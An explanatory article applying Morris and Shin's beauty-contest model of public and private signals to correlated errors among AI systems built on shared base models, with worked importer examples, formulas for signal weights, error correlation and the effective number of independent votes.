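# Shared signals and correlated errors across AI systems built on common foundations

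## What it means for AI systems to share signals and errors

Many AI systems are built on the same base models, training data and benchmarks, so they tend to be right and wrong in the same cases. A base model is a large trained model that developers adapt into many products and agents. Researchers have studied this pattern mostly in large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in text. Sharing these foundations can make a group of systems either more accurate or less accurate. Economists have had a theory of when shared information helps or hurts a group since 2002, though it was developed with central banks and investors in mind.

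Suppose ten importers each ask their own AI product how many days a container will need from Shanghai to Rotterdam next month. The products have different brands, and each can read its own customer's shipping records, but the ten developers all started from the same base model. The answers range from 31 to 35 days and average 33. The ships take 41 days because carriers have begun to sail around Africa. All ten estimates are too low because the base model learned mostly from text written before that change.

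The 41 days is the *state*, the true value that the systems are meant to estimate (economists write it θ). Each product missed it by between six and ten days. The base model contributes an eight-day error shared by all ten products, and each product adds its own error of up to two days in either direction. Averaging the answers removes the individual errors, since one product's overshoot offsets another's undershoot, but it leaves the shared eight-day error unchanged, even with ten more products from the same base. Someone who saw only the ten answers would probably trust them more because they were so close together.

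A *signal* is evidence about the state that contains some error. Suppose a port authority publishes a weekly bulletin on transit times. All ten products read it, and every importer knows that the others' products read it too, which makes it a *public signal* (y). If the bulletin is wrong, the error affects all the importers at once. An importer's shipping records, which nobody else can see, are a *private signal* (x_i, where i identifies the importer).

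The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, and the variance is the average squared error. If an importer's records are typically off by two days, their variance is 4 and their precision is 1/4. A bulletin that is typically off by four days has a variance of 16 and a precision of 1/16. An importer who wanted only an accurate estimate would therefore give its records four times as much weight as the bulletin, so the bulletin would get one fifth of the total weight. α usually denotes the precision of the public signal, and β that of the private signals. *Overweighting* means giving the public signal more influence than its precision alone would justify, which in this example is any weight above one fifth.

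No importer sees the base model's eight-day mistake. Each believes it is getting a separate reading of its own records, but all ten readings contain the same mistake. This is a *hidden common error* (ξ), a mistake shared by signals that look private.

One bad forecast proves little, since ten careful, unconnected forecasters could all have missed the same rerouting. *Error correlation* (ρ) measures how strongly two systems' errors go together across many questions, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 for three LLMs on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation determines the *effective number of votes*, which is the number of independent systems that would carry as much information as the correlated group. For the importers' ten products, that number could be little more than one.

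The case is invented but plausible. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, whose weights anyone can download, and counted the new adaptations that developers published. In February 2026, 69% of new adaptations were based on models from Alibaba's Qwen family. This shows how far developers' choices can converge, but it does not give the chance that two commercial products share a base, because Qwen includes many models and a published adaptation is not necessarily a product in use. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives to a single IBM model and finds that models in the same family resemble each other significantly.

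Buyers cannot always find out whether AI products share a base model. In March 2026 a user of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, intercepted the product's requests and found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, and a co-founder said that not disclosing the base was a mistake. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes an employee's estimate that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from that base. The estimate does not show how many of Kimi's errors remain in Composer 2.

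### The beauty contest

The economic theory starts from a newspaper competition that Keynes imagined in 1936 in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors. A competitor's own taste is then a poor guide, and so is an estimate of other people's taste, because the others are not voting for their favourites either. Competitors end up "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes believed that some went further. He argued that professional investors do much the same with shares. He acknowledged that there were also serious-minded investors, and that it made a vast difference to a market whether they or the game-players had more influence.

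In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin model agents who are each penalized for being far from the true state and for being far from the other agents. The *coordination motive* (r), between 0 and 1, is the weight on being close to the others instead of close to the state. Each agent also receives one public and one private signal.

If the importers have a reason to care about one another's forecasts, each must guess what the other nine will say. It cannot see their records, but it knows they have all read the bulletin. The bulletin is now evidence about both the ships and the other forecasts, so the importer gives it more than one fifth of the weight. A guess about the others' guesses about everyone else's guesses relies on the bulletin even more, and as the layers of guessing increase without limit, the weight on everything else goes to zero. Morris and Shin stress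 that this overreaction to public information does not require irrationality.

The harm to the group comes from the model's assumption that competition to be near the crowd is zero-sum. One agent's gain from matching others is another's loss, so the group benefits only from being near the state. A more accurate public signal can then leave everyone worse off on average, depending on r and the two precisions.

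### Three reasons why systems agree

Two systems that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. High agreement alone is therefore not evidence of sharing. Researchers need a *null model*, an assumption about how often independent systems would agree. They then need to explain only the agreement above that level, which can come from a shared cause of error, a reward for matching, or copying.

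The importers' products have a shared cause, and no importer needs to know that the others exist. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, isolated this kind of similarity by asking 16 LLMs and a group of people to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, any valid answer earned the reward, and each LLM matched another copy of itself substantially more often than two people matched each other. These questions have no right answer, so the result concerns shared habits rather than shared mistakes, but mistakes would spread through habits of this kind.

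Other versions of the same experiment rewarded subjects for giving the same answer as a partner, or a different one. Copies of an LLM agreed 72% of the time when rewarded for agreeing and 27% when rewarded for differing. People agreed 31% and 3.5% of the time. The gap between the two LLM rates is a response to the reward, and it is the only part of the copies' similarity that belongs in a beauty contest. The 27% rate suggests that their shared habits are hard to override, although it is partly due to LLMs being bad at choosing at random. They did better when told to write out a long list first and then draw from it.

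Seeing what others have done can be enough to make AI systems copy them, even without a common flaw or a reward for copying. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had LLM agents pick four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. They ran each of 13 models in 17 separate "worlds". In one world the agents saw nothing of each other's choices; in the other 16 they saw a running count of earlier recommendations. The agents had no incentive to conform, but in all 13 models the counts shifted recommendations away from the independent pattern. Worlds with the same model and songs ended up with different favourites, whereas random halves of the independent world gave almost the same result. Repeated runs can therefore help distinguish copying from a shared cause of error. A group with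 a shared cause should make the same mistake in each run, while a group that copies agrees within a run and may settle on something else in the next.

Economists have studied copying, which they call herding, since 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues published models of it. Morris and Shin distinguish their own theory from these models. Both theories describe a loss of useful private information, they write, but "the mechanisms are very different". In a herd, an agent follows earlier choices because they seem to contain evidence. In Morris and Shin's beauty contest, all the agents can act simultaneously, without seeing each other, and still put too much weight on the public signal.

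A situation is a beauty contest only if it rewards participants for matching each other. The importers as first described are not in one, because each wants to meet its container on the right day and would be glad to be the only one that did. Their r is therefore zero, though it would not be if they were freight traders whose profits depended on guessing where rivals would set their prices. Explaining the importers' shared eight-day miss by overweighting would also suggest the wrong remedy, because rewarding the products for accuracy alone changes nothing if they were never rewarded for anything else.

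Real groups of AI systems can share errors for more than one reason, and those reasons can reinforce each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that receives answers from one of two outside systems, both wrong equally often. One system makes random mistakes, while the other makes mistakes that the receiving model is itself inclined to make. The paper argues that the receiver adopts more of the second system's errors because they look plausible to it. If that is right, copying does the most harm among products already built on a common foundation.

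### Where the parts of an AI system fit

Morris and Shin's paper does not cover AI, so applying it to AI systems requires a separate argument for each component. A signal is public only if all the agents see it and know that the others see it.

A base model usually fails that test and is better treated as a source of hidden common error. Morris and Shin assume that private signals are independent, but they remark that real ones probably have "shared raw ingredients" and sketch a version in which one common noise term, ξ, enters everyone's private signal. A base model is a shared ingredient in this sense. Agents that know they run on the same model might be an exception, because they could coordinate on its usual answer, much as they would on a public signal. When Ballestero and colleagues told LLMs that they faced an identical copy, the models' written reasoning about their partner changed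 a good deal, but on average the outcomes barely moved.

SUERF's *Unpacking the AI supply chain* places training data one layer below the base models, which developers then adapt into applications. Errors in the data are hidden in the same way as errors in a base model, but they can reach further because rival companies may train on the same text. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether shared components make decision-makers' outcomes more alike. Shared training data reliably did, while shared base models gave mixed results that depended heavily on how developers had adapted them. A common base is therefore a reason to look for a hidden common error, but it does not establish how large the error is.

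Retrieved documents, the pages that a product looks up before it answers, come closest to a true public signal, and the port bulletin is an example. The second half of the test still matters, because products that all use the bulletin without information that the others use it will share its error but have no reason to overweight it. An AI system's output can also be a public signal for people. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models a credibility label that every user of a social network sees beside a story, and treats it as a common public signal that enters each user's judgement as the same fixed term.

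A shared element is easier to correct for when it is visible. An analyst who sees that all ten answers cite the same bulletin can count it once, but may count a hidden common error ten times. *DarkForest* (2026) starts from this problem in proposing a way to combine answers from several LLMs. It treats each model's answer as a private signal about the unknown right answer, and notes that the combining system cannot distinguish agreement based on independent evidence from agreement caused by correlated error.

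Benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compare models, fit least neatly. A benchmark score is a public signal to developers about which model or training method is best, not about the answer to any customer's question. If buyers choose by rank, developers have a reason to give the benchmark more weight than its accuracy justifies. This only loosely resembles a coordination motive, because developers are rewarded for scoring high, not for being close to their competitors. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also pass into the products that developers tune to it, producing common errors that are hidden from customers.

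### Accuracy and joint failure

Sharing can improve the collective accuracy of a group of AI systems but also make their joint failures worse, so anyone judging the group has to consider both effects. Suppose ten firms use ten different systems, each wrong on 10% of questions, and the systems' errors are independent. All ten will be wrong together on about one question in ten billion. If the firms switch to a single shared model that is wrong on only 5% of questions, each firm's error rate halves, but all ten are now wrong together on one question in twenty.

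Researchers call it a *monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, and a *polyculture* when each relies on a different one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that monoculture carries risks even without an unexpected shock. They describe the usual view as being that a more accurate common algorithm improves decisions in normal conditions, but that a shock can make the results dramatically worse. A *common shock* is one event or input that makes many systems fail at the same time, as the rerouting around Africa did to the importers.

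Insurers have begun to worry about correlated AI failures, since their business depends on customers not all having losses at once. A report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published in November 2026 separates concentration risk, where many firms depend on the same technology providers, from correlation risk, where different systems respond or fail in similar ways. With correlation risk, every system may keep running while all of them make the same bad decision. The report gives informed opinion about where the exposure lies. It draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, also lists third-party dependencies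 and market correlations among the vulnerabilities that AI may bring to finance.

The first steps in judging a particular group are to calculate how much weight the shared signal gets and to decide whether collective accuracy means the accuracy of one pooled answer or of many separate decisions. The next are to measure how strongly the errors correlate, trace the correlation to its source, and test whether the agents actually follow the shared signal. The last steps are to estimate how much of the group could fail at once and, only then, to choose a remedy.

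## Calculating how much weight the shared signal gets

In Morris and Shin's model, the weight of a shared signal depends only on its precision (α), the precision of the private signals (β) and the coordination motive (r). The same three numbers determine how far the agents' answers miss the truth and how strongly their errors correlate.

### From the payoff to the weight

After seeing its two signals, y and x_i, each agent chooses an action a_i, such as an importer's forecast in days. The agent's payoff is

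u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

The squared term penalizes an action's distance from the state. L_i is the average squared distance between agent i's action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over the whole population. Subtracting L̄ makes the contest zero-sum, so the group's loss is the average squared error of its members' actions.

The action that maximizes this payoff is

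a_i = (1 − r)E_i(θ) + rE_i(ā)

where ā is the average action and E_i stands for agent i's best estimate given its two signals. Its best estimate of the state weights each signal by its precision: E_i(θ) = (αy + βx_i)/(α + β). Estimating the average action is harder, because that depends on how the others use their own signals.

Suppose everyone else puts weight k on the private signal and 1 − k on the public one. The model has infinitely many agents, so their private errors cancel and the average action is kθ + (1 − k)y. Agent i can see y and has only θ left to estimate. Putting that estimate into the best reply gives agent i a private weight of β(rk + 1 − r)/(α + β). All the agents face the same problem, so in equilibrium this weight must equal k. Solving for k gives

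a_i = [αy + β(1 − r)x_i] / [α + β(1 − r)]

The formula differs from the plain estimate of the state only in multiplying β by 1 − r. An agent with r = 0.75 therefore treats its private signal as if it had a quarter of its real precision.

The importers' bulletin has a precision of 1/16 and their records have a precision of 1/4, so the bulletin gets one fifth of the weight when r = 0. Freight traders with the same signals and r = 0.75 would give the bulletin half the weight.

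### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, explain the extra weight with an example in which each agent sees a public signal, y, and an equally informative private signal. An agent estimating the state gives each signal a weight of one half. The average estimate in the population is then half y and half the state itself, because the private errors cancel. An agent guessing that average knows y but has to estimate the state, and this estimate again puts half its weight on y. The public signal therefore gets three quarters of the weight in the guess. It gets seven eighths when the agent guesses the population's average guess of the average estimate.

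Each further layer multiplies the private signal's weight by β/(α + β). The best reply is a weighted average of all the layers, with weight 1 − r on the agent's own estimate of the state, (1 − r)r on its estimate of the average estimate, (1 − r)r² on the layer above that, and so on. At r = 0.75 and equal precisions, this average gives the public signal a weight of 0.8, which matches the equilibrium formula.

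A single forecaster's best guess today of what they will believe tomorrow is what they believe today, a property called the law of iterated expectations. Average opinion lacks this property when people have different information, and Morris and Shin trace the overreaction to that failure. If the law held for averages, every layer of expectations would reduce to the plain estimate of the state, and r would not affect the weights.

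### When a better public signal does harm

An agent's squared error has a public and a private part. If w is the weight on the public signal, the public signal's error contributes w²/α on average and the private signal's error contributes (1 − w)²/β. Putting in the equilibrium weights gives

expected loss = [α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

The table compares agents that care only about accuracy with agents that have a strong motive to coordinate, with private precision fixed at β = 1.

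| Public precision α | Public weight, r = 0 | Public weight, r = 0.75 | Loss, r = 0 | Loss, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With r = 0, every improvement in the public signal lowers the loss. With r = 0.75, a weak public signal raises the loss by a third, because the agents give it three times the weight its precision warrants. The loss returns to its level without a public signal only when the public signal is half as precise as the private ones. At equal precision the loss is 0.68, which is lower than without the public signal but still well above the 0.50 the group could achieve by weighting the signals by precision.

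Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm when α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is positive only if r is above one half, so harm occurs only if agents care more about matching one another than about matching the truth. More precise private signals always help in this model.

A public signal can leave the group worse off than having none, even when improving the signal would help. It is worse than nothing when α/β is below 2r − 1. At r = 0.75 this threshold is 1/2, while the threshold above which improving the signal helps is 1/8. The freight traders' ratio of 1/4 lies between the two, so they would benefit from either a somewhat better bulletin or no bulletin. Their average squared error is 5, compared with 4 if they had only their records and 3.2 if they used both signals but cared only about accuracy.

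### How likely the harmful case is

Svensson (2006), in *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, accepted the model but disputed the conclusion people had drawn from it. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) peaks at 1/8, when r = 3/4. Making the public signal more precise can therefore do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of a private signal. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, it must be more than ten times. Svensson found this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any single investor does. He took equal precision as a cautious benchmark, and at equal precision having the public signal is better than having none for every value of r.

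Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted both points in their reply. They added that when r is close to 1, a public signal may need high precision to be better than none. At r = 0.95, for example, it must be at least 90% as precise as a private one. By the loss formula, the possible damage also grows with r. At r = 0.95, making the public signal more precise does harm only if α/β is below 0.045, but at that ratio the loss is more than five times what it would be without a public signal.

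Svensson's objection applies to many groups of AI systems. When products retrieve a good reference source and know little else about a question, the source is far more precise than their private information, so overweighting it does little harm. Harm is more likely in the model when products have detailed private records and a vague public bulletin. An error variance eight times as large means a typical error nearly three times as large, which is plausible for a general bulletin compared with a company's own shipping data. Even then, harm can occur only if the coordination motive is above one half.

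### Private signals that share an error with the public one

The reply then turned to a case that Svensson's bound does not cover. The original calculations assume that the errors in all the signals are independent, and Morris, Shin and Tong point out that this would be wrong if a flawed conventional wisdom had taken hold. In their example, two agents each receive a private signal equal to the state plus half of a common noise term z plus half of a noise term of its own. A central bank has two readings of the state, one containing some multiple of z and the other containing only independent noise. The bank can publish either its best combination of the two readings or only the one without z.

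Suppose every noise term has a variance of 1, the bank's contaminated reading contains exactly z, and r = 0.5. The combined estimate has an error variance of one half, so it is twice as precise as the independent reading. Yet the agents' loss is 0.389 when the bank publishes the combined estimate and 0.347 when it publishes the independent reading. If the errors were independent, publishing the more precise estimate could not increase the loss at r = 0.5. Here it does because the combined estimate includes an error that is already in the agents' own information.

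The result depends on the size of the overlap. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the bank's reading contains only half of z, as it would if the bank had collected and averaged the private signals. The loss from publishing the combined estimate then falls to 0.20, well below 0.347. Morris, Shin and Tong left open what value would be reasonable.

Their example is closer than the original model to a group of AI systems adapted from one base model. The base model's mistake corresponds to z. If the port authority also uses a model from that family to write its bulletin, z enters the public signal too. A cruder count of ships that nobody has run through the model could then be more useful to the products than the better-informed bulletin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the comparison, reporting substantially higher error correlation among models that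 share a developer or a base architecture. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents in the example know how much noise they share, while a product's owner may not even know which base model it uses.

Coordination contributes almost nothing to this result. Setting r to zero in the same example gives losses of 0.375 with the combined estimate and 0.333 with the independent reading, almost the same gap as before. So a group whose members have no reason to match each other can still do worse when a more accurate shared source replaces an independent one.

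### What a measured correlation reveals

The equilibrium also implies an error correlation between any two agents. This calculation follows from Morris and Shin's equilibrium and is not a finding about real AI systems. Both agents' errors contain the public part, with variance w²/α, and each adds a private part of its own, with variance (1 − w)²/β. The correlation is the public part's share of the total:

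ρ = α / [α + β(1 − r)²]

At α = β = 1, the correlation is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.8 when r = 0.5 and 0.94 when r = 0.75. A coordination motive can therefore make agents look nearly identical even though half of their information is private.

The formula cannot recover r from the correlation alone, because a high ρ can come from a large r or from a public signal much more precise than the private ones. The average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* fits agents with no coordination motive (r = 0) whose public signal is 3.3 times as precise as their private ones. It also fits r = 0.5 with a public signal 0.84 times as precise, and r = 0.75 with one only 0.21 times as precise. In the first case, the public signal cuts the loss to 0.23 of what it would be without that signal. In the last, it raises the loss to 1.29 times what it would be without the signal, so an analyst who knows only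 that ρ is 0.77 cannot tell whether the public signal greatly reduces the loss or somewhat increases it.

An analyst who also knows the public signal's past errors can settle the matter. Suppose the freight traders' forecasts have a shared error variance of 4 and an individual error variance of 1, which gives ρ = 0.8. If the bulletin's past errors have a variance of 16, a shared variance of 4 means that the traders pass on half of each bulletin error, so w = 0.5. The traders put the other half of the weight on their records. Since this leaves an individual variance of 1, the records' error variance must be 4 and their precision 1/4. With these precisions, accuracy alone would justify giving the bulletin a weight of one fifth, and a weight of one half requires r = 0.75.

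This method fails if the private signals contain a hidden common error. Even with no public signal, agents' errors will correlate at 0.77 if the variance of the common error (ξ) is 3.3 times that of each agent's own noise. An analyst who attributed this correlation to the bulletin would infer a coordination motive that did not exist. The analyst would find the mistake by checking whether the forecasts change when the bulletin does.

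### Whether matching has any value for the group

Judging whether the extra weight on the public signal is a fault requires knowing more than r. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, distinguish how much agents care about matching from how much they should care, given everybody's payoffs. They call the latter the socially optimal degree of coordination, written here as r*. The best weight on the public signal is α/[α + β(1 − r*)], the equilibrium formula with r* in place of r. Agents put too much weight on the public signal only if r is greater than r*.

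In Morris and Shin's zero-sum model, r* is zero. Angeletos and Pavan compare this model with a group in which each agent loses by being far from the average, with no offsetting gain to anyone else. There r* equals r, so the public weight of 0.8 at equal precisions and r = 0.75 is the right one, and a better signal of either kind always helps. In their investment model, each firm's return rises with total investment, so a firm that invests also benefits the others. Firms ignore that benefit when deciding how much to invest, which makes r* twice as large as r, so they give the public signal too little weight.

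The agents' behaviour does not show which of these groups they belong to. Bassetto (2024), in *More on Social Value of Information*, a set of teaching slides on the paper, stresses that models with the same private behaviour can imply different harms and benefits to others, and therefore different policies. For AI systems, this means considering how the group's answers will be used. Ten coding agents writing parts of one program should care about matching because the parts have to fit together, but ten trading agents trying to outguess one another gain nothing collectively from matching.

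Angeletos and Pavan also divide the effect of a new signal into its effects on accuracy (how precise each agent's estimate is) and commonality (how strongly the agents' estimation errors correlate). Commonality equals α/(α + β), the same as ρ at r = 0. A better public signal raises both, while a better private signal raises accuracy and lowers commonality. If the agents would do the right thing with complete information, accuracy always helps, so a better public signal can do harm only through commonality. If they would act wrongly even with complete information, better information of either kind may lead them further from the best outcome, so checking the weights is not enough.

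### When some agents matter more than others

All these models assume that every agent cares equally about every other. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2026) gives each pair of agents its own coordination motive and counts matching as a real benefit, so it drops Morris and Shin's zero-sum assumption. If all agents have equally strong ties overall, a public signal always helps, and it helps more as the ties become stronger. The signal can do harm when a small, tightly connected core has many followers on the periphery.

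An agent's weight on the public signal is then proportional to its centrality, a measure that counts its direct and indirect ties and discounts the longer chains. If private signals are nine times as precise as the public one, precision alone would justify a public weight of 0.1. Suppose two core agents each have a coordination motive of 0.95 towards the other, and a follower has a motive of 0.2 towards one of them. Murayama's formulas give the core agents a public weight of 0.69 and the follower 0.22. The follower would be better off without the public signal, because the core agents' actions have moved so far from the state that following them leads to large losses. The core agents gain from the signal. With these numbers, the group as a whole is worse off with the signal once there are 18 or more followers.

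A market would have this shape if two large AI pricing services watched each other closely and many small ones watched those two. An average r for the whole market would hide the problem, so the analyst would need to know which services are trying to match which others, and how strongly.

### When agents gain by being different

Some agents do better when they act differently from others, such as drivers choosing a road or firms deciding how much of a product to make. The same formula gives their equilibrium weights, with a negative r. At equal precisions and r = −1, the public signal gets one third of the weight instead of one half, and the error correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Morris and Shin describe this as overreacting to private information, since agents accentuate their differences to avoid acting alike.

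The prediction depends on agents correctly working out what the others will do, and agents built on one model may all make the same mistake about that. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on one GPT model chose repeatedly between two roads that became slower as more agents used them. With a daily message that named the less-crowded road, the average journey took 64 minutes. When an added sentence warned that many drivers would probably switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one and the average rose to 95 minutes, although an agent that switched alone could have saved 69 minutes. Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

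The experiment does not test the formula directly, because the agents had no private evidence about an unknown state. But it shows that rewarding copies of a model for differing may not be enough to make them differ. Two other model families also shifted away from the recommended road after the warning, but they did not consistently choose the other one, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

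### Where a coordination motive could come from

A developer can create a coordination motive during training. Some developers train an LLM without an answer key by having it answer each question many times and rewarding the answers that match the majority. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, object that such a reward "conflates agreement with correctness". Because the reward has no term for the truth, it sets r to 1 in Morris and Shin's model, a limit they exclude. Any unanimous answer would then be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what the LLM tended to answer before this training.

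*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. If the majority answer is false, training rewards it, the model gives it more often, and its majority grows in the next round. False majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Chen and colleagues let the majority propose an answer but reward it only if the proof checker Lean verifies it, so the reward again depends on whether the answer is correct. On three models trained on mathematics, their method outperformed the other methods that use no answer key.

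In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) found majority rewards less dangerous than this account suggests. In five models, training updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates from correct answers, even though many of the votes were wrong. The errors had no common pattern across questions, so they cancelled out. Randomly changing up to 30% of the correct labels also left the direction intact, but changing the same share according to one rule destroyed it. Training on correct answers still produced the better model. The danger for systems with a common foundation therefore depends mainly on whether the majority's mistakes follow a rule, as they would if a base model always left out the rerouting around Africa.

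Majority-vote training teaches a model to match its own most common answers, not those of a rival product. Two companies' models will become more alike through this training only if they already tend to give the same answers. The method doesn't reward a product for matching its competitors after deployment, so it is weak evidence that a group of deployed systems is in a beauty contest.

Markets give traders a more direct reason to predict what others believe. Allen and colleagues study traders who must sell before an asset pays out, so they care about what the next buyers will think it is worth. These traders aren't rewarded for matching each other, but each price depends on the average expectation of the next price, which creates the same layers of beliefs about beliefs. In the simplest version of the model, with equally precise public and private signals, the public signal gets a weight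 of one half when one period remains and seven eighths when three remain. AI agents that trade over short horizons would face the same incentive, even if their developers had tried to make them accurate.

Compatibility can also create a coordination motive. A coding agent may choose a library because other agents use it, and a company may choose a data format because its suppliers' systems can read it. Economists call this a network effect, and *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) examines LLM agents in such settings. The user benefits from the match in these cases, so r* is above zero and some extra weight on public information is desirable. A strong coordination motive is most worrying when matching brings private gains but no common benefit, as in a trading contest.

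### What remains if the coordination motive is zero

Many AI products have no reason to match one another, so for them r is zero. If they also judge their signals correctly, they give the public signal exactly the weight its precision justifies, and making that signal more precise lowers each product's expected error as long as the signals' errors are independent. The products' errors still correlate, at ρ = α/(α + β), which affects the accuracy of a pooled answer and the chance that they all fail together. But this correlation results from using good evidence, and the beauty contest is no reason to withhold that evidence.

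Products can still misjudge their signals. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a model adopts another system's errors because it is inclined to make them itself. This gives a shared mistake too much weight, even though nothing rewards the model for matching. People can make a related mistake about AI output. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* warns that when many users follow the same credibility label, its influence can look like independent agreement, and later users may count it again.

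A hidden common error can also push the weights in the opposite direction. The importers believe that their products' readings of the shipping records have an error variance of 4, so they give the bulletin one fifth of the weight. Suppose the base model typically adds an error of eight days to every reading, which raises the true variance to 68. If the bulletin is free of that error, its weight should be 0.81. The importers' forecasts are typically off by 6.6 days, but would be off by only 3.6 with the right weights.

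Here the group relies too little on the public bulletin. If an analyst saw ten similar forecasts, blamed overweighting and told the importers to trust their own products more, the forecasts would get worse. With a coordination motive of r = 0.75, importers with the same mistaken belief would give the bulletin half the weight, and their typical error would fall to 4.6 days.

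## Working out whether sharing helps a pooled answer

People often use the outputs of several AI systems to make a single decision. Suppose the ten importers belong to an association that averages their forecasts to decide how many unloading slots to book. The association needs only the average to be right, but each importer still schedules its trucks using its own forecast.

### Two meanings of collective accuracy

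The group's accuracy can therefore mean either the typical member's error, which is the average of the members' squared errors, or the error of the average, which is the squared distance between the average forecast and the state.

*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes the diversity prediction theorem, by which the squared error of the average equals the typical member's squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, meaning their variance. Suppose the importers' original ten answers were two each of 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 days, when the ships took 41. The typical member's squared error is 66, the diversity is 2 and the squared error of the average is 64, so averaging removed almost none of the error.

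Since diversity is never negative, the average never does worse than a randomly chosen member would be expected to do, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out. This is true of any set of numbers, so it isn't evidence that a particular group is wise. A wide spread of answers isn't a good sign in itself either. In the economic forecasts that *Wisdom of crowds* examined, the hard questions typically had widely spread estimates.

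### A better public signal can hurt the average

Morris and Shin's main results concern the typical member's error. In an extension, Morris and Shin consider an official who cares only about the average action of n agents. If each agent puts weight k on its private signal and 1 − k on the public one, the expected error of the average is

k²/(nβ) + (1 − k)²/α

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows, because averaging leaves a shared error unchanged. The best weight on private signals is therefore

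k = nβ/(α + nβ)

An agent that wants only its own forecast to be accurate would choose β/(α + β), which is the same formula with n = 1. The table applies both versions of the formula to the importers' bulletin and records, leaving out the base model's hidden error for now.

| Use of the bulletin | Weight on the bulletin | Typical member's error | Error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bulletin | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
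| Best for the average | 0.02 | 3.8 | 0.39 |
| Best for each importer (r = 0) | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| Freight traders (r = 0.75) | 0.50 | 5 | 4.1 |

Publishing the bulletin improves each importer's forecast but more than doubles the error of the association's average. Each importer gives the bulletin a weight of one fifth, which is right for a forecast used alone but too high for one that the association will average with nine others containing the same bulletin.

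A coordination motive makes this much worse, as the freight trader example shows. The traders' public weight of 0.50 comes from a model with infinitely many agents. *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (Elzayn and Schutzman, 2019) solves a version with finitely many agents, where each agent's own action counts towards the average it tries to match. For ten traders, its formula gives a public weight of 0.46 and an average with an error of 3.5, so the smaller group changes little.

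In a very large group the private errors cancel completely. With r = 0, only the public part remains, and the error of the average is

α/(α + β)²

This expression rises with α until the public signal is as precise as a private one, and then falls. At its peak, a group of any size does no better than the average of four agents who never saw the public signal.

By the same algebra, having the public signal improves the average of a group of n agents with r = 0 only if α is greater than (n − 2)β. This threshold follows from Morris and Shin's formulas, but they do not report it. With ten importers, the bulletin would have to be more than eight times as precise as one importer's records. Its typical error would then have to be below 0.7 days, whereas the actual bulletin's typical error is four days.

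The association cannot fix the average by reweighting the forecasts. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that weighting a forecast weights both its shared and its private parts, so giving the private information more influence also gives the shared information more. The association would do better to collect each importer's reading of its own records and count the bulletin once.

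### The floor under a correlated average

The calculation so far requires knowing what each agent read. Often an analyst knows only how large the systems' errors are and how strongly they correlate, but that is enough to work out the error of the average. Suppose n systems each have an error variance of σ², and every pair has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

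σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As systems are added, the second term approaches zero but the first stays at ρσ², so the error variance can't fall below ρσ². At ρ = 0.4, averaging five systems cuts the error variance to 52% of a single system's, averaging ten cuts it to 46%, and no number of systems can bring it below 40%.

An average of m independent systems would have a variance of σ²/m. The m that makes this equal to the expression above is the effective number of votes:

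effective votes = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

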